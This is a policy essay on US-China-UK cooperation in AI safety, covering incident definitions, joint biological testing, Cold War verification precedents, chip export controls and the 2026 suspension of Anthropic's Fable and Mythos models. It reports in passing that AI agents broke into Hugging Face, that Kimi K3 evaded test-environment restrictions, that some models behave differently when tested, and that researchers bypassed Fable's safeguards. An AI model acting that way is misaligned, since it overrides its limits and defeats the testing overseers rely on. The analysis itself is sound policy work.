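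The risk of sharing infrastructure varies widely. AISI already publishes its testing software, Inspect, and another government can use it without learning any British secrets. A shared computing cluster would be much riskier, because a machine that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Rivals have pooled resources on this scale before, in the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, though ITER is nine years behind schedule.

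Evaluations are difficult to share partly because good testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. An evaluator who shared a new trick like this with a rival would be showing it how to improve its own models.

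These ratings are expert judgements. The researchers did not count what leaked from earlier projects, and they did not claim their lists of risks and areas were complete. None of the 22 gave a Chinese affiliation, so a Chinese official might rate the same work differently. No rating is higher than "moderate", so the gap between the easy and hard areas is not large. The researchers say governments should not necessarily avoid the harder areas.

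They also left out the benefits. I would consider this the larger gap if the ratings were to guide policy, since an area can be safe to share because it achieves little.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) supports part of this ranking. It lists "certain" verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. However, this is not independent confirmation, because the Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for the list, Mindermann co-wrote their earlier paper, and Bucknall and Siddiqui both contributed to the Consensus.

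### Agreeing what counts as an AI incident

Washington and Beijing promised each other an incident channel in September 2026 but did not define an incident. To agree on a definition, each government would have to show the other a draft and explain which cases it wanted to include, but it would not have to admit to an incident or describe a model. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments would need to settle how serious an incident must be before anyone reports it, what the report should contain and who should receive it.

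Negotiators could test their definitions on public cases. Almost any definition would cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Kimi K3's evasion of the restrictions in AISI's test environment is harder to classify, because such tests are meant to find this behaviour.

The talks would still reveal a little. If one side insisted on leaving out military systems, the other might wonder why. Each government would also be tempted to choose wording that covered the other's failures more often than its own. But if the talks went badly, the most likely result would be a useless definition rather than a leaked secret.

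Reporting real incidents is a bigger step than defining them. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they may miss the incidents that most need reporting. Casper and Mindermann want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, but a rival could learn from such reports which systems had failed and how.

### Testing a model for help with biological weapons

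A joint biological test would require far more disclosure. Good tests are increasingly needed because, according to Casper and Mindermann, several developers now report that their evaluations cannot rule out a high risk of biological misuse. One testing method is an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do.

The two governments would have to agree on the test tasks. Biological weapons specialists would need to write them, and their questions could reveal which steps they consider hardest. With the answers attached, the questions might amount to a guide. The testers would also have to share their techniques for getting the model to perform at its best. They might want a version without its usual safeguards, to find out what information it can provide when it doesn't refuse. Even the scores are sensitive, because someone trying to build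 a more dangerous model could use them to measure progress.

The rival's weapons specialists would probably receive all this, since a government is unlikely to leave such a test to computer scientists alone.

| Work | What each side discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an incident | Draft wording and preferred cases | The other government's negotiators, and later the public |
| Reporting an incident | A real failure, perhaps an unpublished one | Officials at the other end of the channel |
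| Agreeing on a biological danger threshold | How much help from a model is too much | The other government and, probably, AI developers |
| Jointly testing an open-weight model | Questions, answers and testing techniques | The other government's biologists and model testers |
| Jointly testing an unreleased model | The same, plus access to the model | The same people |

The two governments could disclose less by testing an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Neither would then need to give the other access to a secret model, although the test questions would still be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. Or each government could test models alone, with its own questions, and agree with the other only on the level of danger that should stop a release. Casper and Mindermann suggest that even competitors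 may find it in their interest to cooperate on such thresholds. This last option is probably the most realistic, but the governments would then share only a protocol and not a joint test.

### What the Cold War rivals shared

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Americans obviously did not want Soviet weapons to go off by accident. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were also simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

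*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligent system, so even one country's safety research could improve practice everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, while a technique that keeps an AI model under control can make it reliable enough for a rival to use much more widely, perhaps in its armed forces.

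The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was a two-sided and much more complicated exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it and disagreed about how to measure the explosions. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) explains that the United States relied on seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The State Department estimated that a 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration wanted to put a cable in the ground near the bomb and time the shock wave, which travels faster after a bigger explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic methods.

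The two governments agreed to try both methods at each other's test sites. Their agreement was 105 single-spaced pages long. Each side let in the other's experts and handed over seismic records, geological information and estimated yields for five of its past tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bomb designs secret when they measured each other's nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know how big the explosion should be. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home, and the visitors used cables to measure the explosion. The cables could also have picked up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which would have revealed sensitive details of the bomb's design, so American engineers built their recording equipment to avoid measuring the pulse.

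The first explosion, in Nevada that August, cast doubt on American claims about the accuracy of the cable method, which the Reagan administration favoured. The expected yield was about 140 kilotons, and the American seismic network reportedly confirmed it, but the two cable readings were slightly over 150 and slightly over 160 kilotons. Lamb calculated that if the method was as accurate as the State Department said, the odds of two such high readings were about one in 300.

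The treaty was finally ready for ratification in 1990, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes this to the confidence that the scientists built at the two sites. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces its later work with Russian nuclear scientists to the experiment. But relations had already begun to improve under Mikhail Gorbachev, and both governments had asked their weapons scientists to help. The experiment is therefore better evidence that scientists can solve a problem their leaders want solved than that they can make leaders want to solve it.

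An equivalent for AI is also hard to imagine at the moment. The experiment served a treaty with an agreed limit, and the United States and China have no such limit on AI. The visitors needed only one number from each explosion, which they could measure without learning how the bomb worked. No comparable number exists for a model's danger, so testers have to use the model at length, which could let them distil it. Some models also behave differently when tested, and AI Safety in China reported that researchers at Fudan University found more capable models more prone to this. Washington would also need the cooperation of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas the Cold War governments owned their bombs.

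### What scientists already do together

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated on AI far more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues examined publication data from the Emerging Technology Observatory and found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the foreign country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans. China stayed first through the end of the data, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

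The researchers excluded incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024, so the data don't cover the years when governments came to treat frontier models as a security problem. The 2025 paper on unlearning shows that some collaboration between American and Hong Kong universities continued, but one paper is not enough to establish a trend. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of how sensitive the research is, since academics who publish together have already decided that anyone may read the result. They must also comply with sanctions and export rules.

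Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, shows how hard it can be to say who gains from such work. In 2015 its researchers introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. An American could reasonably see the laboratory as either a scientific triumph or help for a competitor.

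Senior scientists have also tried to influence governments directly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, where Siddiqui works, organises these unofficial dialogues. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, participants have included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

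The IDAIS scientists' first statement, from Oxford in 2023, called for global action. In Beijing the next year, they proposed red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from their September meeting in Venice, focused on institutions. It contained the proposals on emergencies, safety frameworks and verification that Singer urged Lammy to take to China a month later. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concentrated on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

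The Singapore Consensus is broader and closer to government. Singapore hosted the first meeting in April 2025, and more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The second, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People from AISI and a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also contributed, all in their individual capacities. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American government.

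Both editions of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. The comparison leaves out the regulators, who can ground an unsafe aircraft even if its maker objects. The second edition is slightly more cautious about what competitors will share. The first, published in 2025, described areas of mutual interest as information that developers would see as in their own interest to share widely. A year later the definition covered work with "minimal downside risks", though low risk alone does not give developers a reason to do the work.

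### Has any of this changed official policy?

Singapore is the clearest case. Its minister Josephine Teo named updating the Consensus and improving testing tools as priorities for the next 12 months, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. But Singapore was already sponsoring the work and is not one of the rivals.

The scientists may have influenced Chinese policy. They set out their red lines in Beijing in 2024, and the government's safety framework covered self-copying and power-seeking AI later that year. Chinese scholars with good standing at home, such as Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, have taken part in the unofficial meetings. Officials could have picked up these concerns from them, or from widely available research.

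China's detailed rules, however, still omitted the scientists' main worries more than half a year after the Venice statement. In April 2025 officials published the final version of the generative AI security standard, from which they had earlier dropped chemical and biological weapons. It lists 31 risks, but not those weapons, deception, self-replication or malware, according to AI Safety in China. Companies effectively have to follow the standard when they register their services.

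There is even less evidence of influence in Washington. The hacks of 2026 are a simpler explanation for the incident channel, though it resembles the emergency preparations that the scientists proposed in Venice. The Trump administration has also kept its distance from international scientific work that its predecessor supported. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition of the report that began at Bletchley Park, had advisers nominated by twenty-nine nations. The United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, according to Bengio (quoted in Equitable Futures, *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, 2026). He called the refusal largely symbolic, since the report did not depend on American support.

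Governments may want something different from what scientists are offering. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting in 2026. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone put capacity-building first. The American official who spoke at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth.

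## Do export controls obstruct safety cooperation?

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or person, and governments often refuse the licence. Chinese officials complained about American controls on AI chips at the Geneva talks in 2024, and Chinese commentators still blame them for the lack of trust. The chip controls have strained the talks but have not prevented them, and they hardly limit what scientists would need to test a model together. The controls on knowledge and people get less attention, but they could stop some kinds of joint testing.

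### How the American controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list that gives each sensitive type of product a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses nearly all of them, and others under "case-by-case review", which gives the applicant a reasonable chance of approval.

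BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies, universities and other organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to send a listed organisation any American product or technology, even if unlisted organisations in the same country can buy it freely.

American controls also cover goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence because the factory used American software or machinery, as nearly all advanced factories do. In October 2023 BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, 13 organisations in all. Any factory making chips for them then needed a licence to deliver the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

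BIS added two more rules of this kind in December 2024, along with controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and "impairing its development of an indigenous semiconductor industry". Chinese officials therefore know from the stated aims that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI.

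### Where the line for chips falls

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number it multiplies. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as one that does 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers.

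Nvidia rates the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, so the H200's score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The older H100 has the same score because Nvidia lists the same speed for both chips, which differ mainly in memory. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a speed of 296 trillion operations a second for the H20, which Nvidia made for China, so the H20's score is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

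| Chip | 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |

Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. A chip with a lower score also needs one if its TPP is at least 2,400 with at least 1.6 points per square millimetre of silicon, or at least 1,600 with at least 3.2 points per square millimetre. The H100 and H200 score far above 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the second limit. It has 814 square millimetres of silicon and so about 2.9 points per square millimetre, which is 0.3 below the density in the third limit.

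Two newer limits determine which chips have a chance of a licence. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications for China case by case if the chip scores less than 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but the exporter still needs a licence and must meet several conditions. For instance, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and China may receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received.

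BIS used the same unit in November 2026, when it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now counts as restricted if it gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each.

This is a lot of computing power for a safety test. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, and the limit allows more than 90 groups of eight. Training large models for research would require far more, but the chip rules would seldom hinder scientists who wanted to test a finished model.

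### From the first chip ban to licensed sales

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022. The first version depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole a year later, and Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20.

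In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers. The rule required licences to export chips to most countries but exempted close allies. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) recount, and never enforced it.

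In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 chip needed a licence after all, but in the summer it let sales resume. Then, in September, the Chinese government itself banned its companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

Much the same happened with the H200, which scores about 6.7 times as high. On 8 December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it if the United States received a 25 per cent payment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government collects this payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for laboratory testing.

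American permission did not lead to many deliveries. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing was reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had passed through the United States, a detour that lets Washington inspect and tax them.

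In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Both companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

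Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and similar licensed chips to China in November, without explaining why. It had just reported $2.4 billion of such sales in one quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because selling all 600,000 that quarter would imply a price of $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales at another time or the estimate is too high.

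On 16 November, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued the rule on rented chips, which took effect three days later. Exporters now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same rule finally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies may apply for older chips but may not buy the newest, and they have lost much of their freedom to rent either.

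### Controls on knowledge and people

An American company can break export law without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not cover colleagues with permanent residence in the United States, published information, or research that scientists intend to publish.

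These exemptions protect most academic safety research. A Chinese and an American scientist can write a paper together about how models deceive their testers, or study an open-weight model that anyone can download. The law matters more when the work uses secret information. The control list omits most safety methods, so an American could usually share an unpublished one with an ordinary Chinese university, but would probably need a licence to share it with an organisation on the Entity List.

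Some of the listed organisations are obvious partners for safety work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the meeting in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. BIS put the academy on the list a year later. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and BIS listed it in January 2025. BIS accused both organisations of helping China's armed forces, and both denied it. Because of the listings, an American laboratory has to consult a lawyer before sharing anything unpublished with them.

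Washington has already dealt with a similar problem in technical standards. After it listed Huawei in 2019, American companies became wary of standards meetings that Huawei's engineers attended, which left Chinese firms with more influence there. BIS responded with an exemption that, since 2022, has let companies release many kinds of less sensitive technology to listed organisations without a licence for work on a standard. It widened the exemption in 2024.

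| Joint work | Do the chip controls matter? | Do the controls on knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety paper | No | No, if everything in it is for publication |
| Drafting a standard with a listed company | No | Mostly exempt |
| Testing an open-weight model | Rarely | Only for unpublished methods, mainly with listed partners |
| Testing an unreleased American model | Rarely | Possibly, and BIS can demand a licence at short notice |
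| Sharing a large computing cluster | Yes | Possibly |

BIS could write a similar exemption for safety testing while keeping all its chip controls. The exemption would have to exclude testing techniques that could help a rival improve its own models.

### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

The US government can quickly extend these controls to a finished model, as it did on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government ordered the company that day to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

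The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of these safeguards and make Fable find weaknesses in software. Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company was already giving away. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

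Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls completely. His letter said Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026).

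The order's legal basis was uncertain. Foreign customers received answers from a model on American computers, not the model itself, and Ben Murphy, an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that the main export control law covered this. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, said the order came with little notice, whereas companies usually learn about chip controls in advance and can plan for them.

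The order did more harm to cooperation between allies than to anything planned with China, since Anthropic already barred users in China. Four days before The Stack published *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*, the head of AISI's testing team announced that the team had broken through some of Fable's safeguards within hours. The government had issued the order in response to a safety problem, but Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Stack that AISI could not help Anthropic fix such weaknesses while the order was in force.

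*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, concluded that even allied users could lose access to a frontier model overnight. A Chinese institute would have to expect even less reliable access. Any plan for American and Chinese scientists to test an unreleased model would need the US government's written approval in advance, and a promise not to withdraw that approval during testing.

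### Britain's controls

Britain has its own export licences, but it makes few of the chips that Chinese AI companies want. Its law also differs from America's on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country. British controls mostly apply when technology leaves the country, so a conversation with a foreign colleague in London normally needs no licence unless it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

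Britain vets foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires Chinese citizens and many other foreigners to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they study or do research in sensitive subjects at postgraduate level. Americans and citizens of several other allied countries are exempt. The scheme could keep a Chinese specialist out of a joint project in Britain or delay their start for months, but it would not affect a meeting in Beijing.

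The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo deals, including those for companies and ideas. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell most of its stake in a chip factory in Newport, Wales. A safety agreement under which a Chinese partner acquired British software or patents might need the same scrutiny.

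Britain's controls on company sales and student admissions do not explain why its dialogues with China have produced so little, since exchanging incident reports or test results requires neither. The controls are more relevant to long research projects, which neither government has proposed for AI safety.

The American limit on rented computing power applies to data centres anywhere, including Britain. A British data centre that served Chinese companies above the limit would need American permission to install advanced chips.

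### China's rare-earth controls

China has built a similar system around materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles and in some chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration announced new chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other materials important for electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

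The contest peaked that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on the list. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. Officials would review case by case any exports for use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses. These measures closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

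After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October, both governments backed down. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the pause.

The exchange is the clearest evidence that export controls give a government something to bargain with, and it shows that China can use them just as effectively. An American official who wanted a safety promise in return for chips would have to consider what Beijing might demand for its magnets.

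### Poison, leverage or neither?

Critics argue that export controls make China less willing to cooperate and more determined to do without American technology. The complaints at Geneva support the first claim. In support of the second, ITIF argues that the ban on the H20 "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because it protected Chinese chipmakers from competition. Those chipmakers have made progress, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP score of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

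But China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, as its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan shows. When Washington relaxed the controls in 2025 and 2026, Beijing still discouraged Chinese companies from buying first the H20 chip and then the H200. The controls may have permanently convinced Chinese leaders that American supplies were unreliable, or those leaders may have wanted self-reliance all along. Either way, selling China more chips now would probably not create much goodwill.

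Supporters reply that the controls buy time. The Council on Foreign Relations calls them China's biggest constraint in AI and expected the H200 to be better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years. The number of chips may matter more than the quality of each one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that developers need huge numbers of chips for research and serving customers as well as training. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that China would buy more than 2 million advanced chips in a year if there were no restrictions.

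The 2026 rules would still have limited China's purchases of H200 chips to half the number sold in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* estimates US sales at about 2 million, so China could have bought up to 1 million over the life of the product, half of what it might have wanted in a single year.

Renting computing power overseas has weakened this effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centres could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. Chinese companies clearly want American chips, whatever their government prefers.

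Any time gained through export controls helps safety only if someone uses it for safety work. The controls were in force for three years before the hacks of 2026, and American developers used those years mainly to build stronger models. In September Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow AI development. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that the race would have been faster without them, but nobody can measure how much faster.

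The public record further weakens the case for using export controls as leverage on AI safety. The United States may have such leverage, but it has eased controls in exchange for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. There is no public sign that it has ever offered China chips in return for a commitment on AI safety.

Beijing's behaviour also casts doubt on the value of the offer. It is keeping H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to accept inspections of its laboratories to get more of them. The newest Blackwell chips might tempt it more, but Washington is least willing to sell those because doing so would give up much of the lead that the controls exist to protect.

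The third position is that governments can negotiate about safety and restrict exports at the same time. Cold War history supports this. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom from around 1950 until 1994, including in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. Sun Chenghao's argument that incident warnings do not require strategic trust also supports this position.

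In 2026, however, the same people were handling both export controls and the AI dialogue. Trade negotiators ran the dialogue. The Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips, but BIS described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Treasury therefore helped write new restrictions on Chinese AI companies in the same month that its secretary, Scott Bessent, promoted an AI dialogue with Beijing. This arrangement makes it easy to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, which is useful when a deal is close but dangerous if relations worsen.

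Concern about relations with China can also weaken the controls. Lutnick's department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

### Talks under tighter and looser controls

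The export controls do not appear to have decided whether the governments talked, because talks did not consistently stop when Washington tightened the controls and resume when it relaxed them.

| Period | American controls | What happened on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened | China signs the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to talks |
| May 2024 | Kept in place | Geneva talks produce nothing |
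| November–December 2024 | Tightened two weeks after the Lima summit | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear decisions |
| January–April 2025 | Tightened, with the diffusion rule and H20 ban | No US–China talks |
| May–August 2025 | Relaxed | No US–China talks |
| September–November 2025 | Tightened, then partly suspended | A friendly line about AI at Busan |
| December 2025–May 2026 | Relaxed, with H200 sales | Trump and Xi agree to talks |
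| September 2026 | Kept in place | Officials meet; leaders agree to the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Tightened | Shenzhen summit goes ahead, with an understanding on military AI |

Relaxing export controls is neither necessary for safety talks nor enough to produce them. The governments reached agreements both after controls tightened and after they were relaxed, and in 2025 they held no talks under either condition. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after BIS closed the gaps in its first chip rule. In the summer of 2025, China gained access to the H20 chip, but no safety talks followed.

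The record cannot show that the controls are harmless. It covers only nine short periods, and the American president changed in the middle. Washington never removed the controls, so nobody knows how China would have behaved without them. The timing is also misleading, because talks and restrictions both cluster around summits. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions shortly before he meets Xi. A restriction used as a bargaining tactic will fall close to a meeting even if it makes the meeting less productive.

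Checking whether talks happened is also a weak test, because export controls could have done harm by keeping topics off the agenda. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to cripple their industry may agree to a warning line but refuse to discuss their laboratories' failures, and a list of meetings would not show that refusal.

Britain offers a rough comparison. It has no AI chip industry to withhold from China, and chip controls are not a major dispute between the two governments, yet their dialogues have not led to joint action either. Britain has other reasons for caution, but its experience suggests that most of the work needed for cooperation would remain even if the United States lifted its chip controls.

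## Do different rules and rival forums prevent common standards?

A common standard would let governments judge an AI model by the same tests and describe its failures in the same terms. China, the United States and Britain have no common standard for frontier models. They regulate AI at different points and have backed different international bodies. These differences would make it much harder to agree on binding rules for developers. They are a weaker explanation for why Washington and Beijing have not even agreed on a definition of an AI incident, since neither would have to change its laws to accept one.

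### What triggers a duty in each country

In China, most binding duties apply only to companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that such a company may have to pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch. Afterwards it must police content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Regulators can also inspect its training data and algorithms, but only because it offers a public service.

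Three national standards, in effect since November 2025, set out what companies should test for. The main one groups its 31 risks into violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and dangers specific to certain fields. Companies must fine-tune a model on at least 200 examples for each risk. They also give officials their lists of forbidden keywords and their test datasets when they register, according to AI Safety in China. The final text cut the share of human feedback in training that should serve security rather than ability from 30 per cent in the draft to 3 per cent.

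Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that these rules reflect Chinese officials' main worries, such as deepfakes of political leaders, "wrong" answers about Taiwan, and chatbots that make people psychologically dependent.

The dangers that Western safety researchers discuss appear in a different, non-binding document. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced this document, the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, on 14 September. A standards committee, TC260, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether AI could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. According to Zhao, the framework covers models that deceive their evaluators and calls for developers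 to check safety during training. But it gives outside evaluators no right to observe the training.

China therefore has detailed requirements for political content but only advice about loss of control. That advice could become requirements over time. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) describes how the framework shapes national standards, which then shape each industry's rules. But risks can be dropped along the way, as when the 31-risk standard lost its early references to deception and self-replication.

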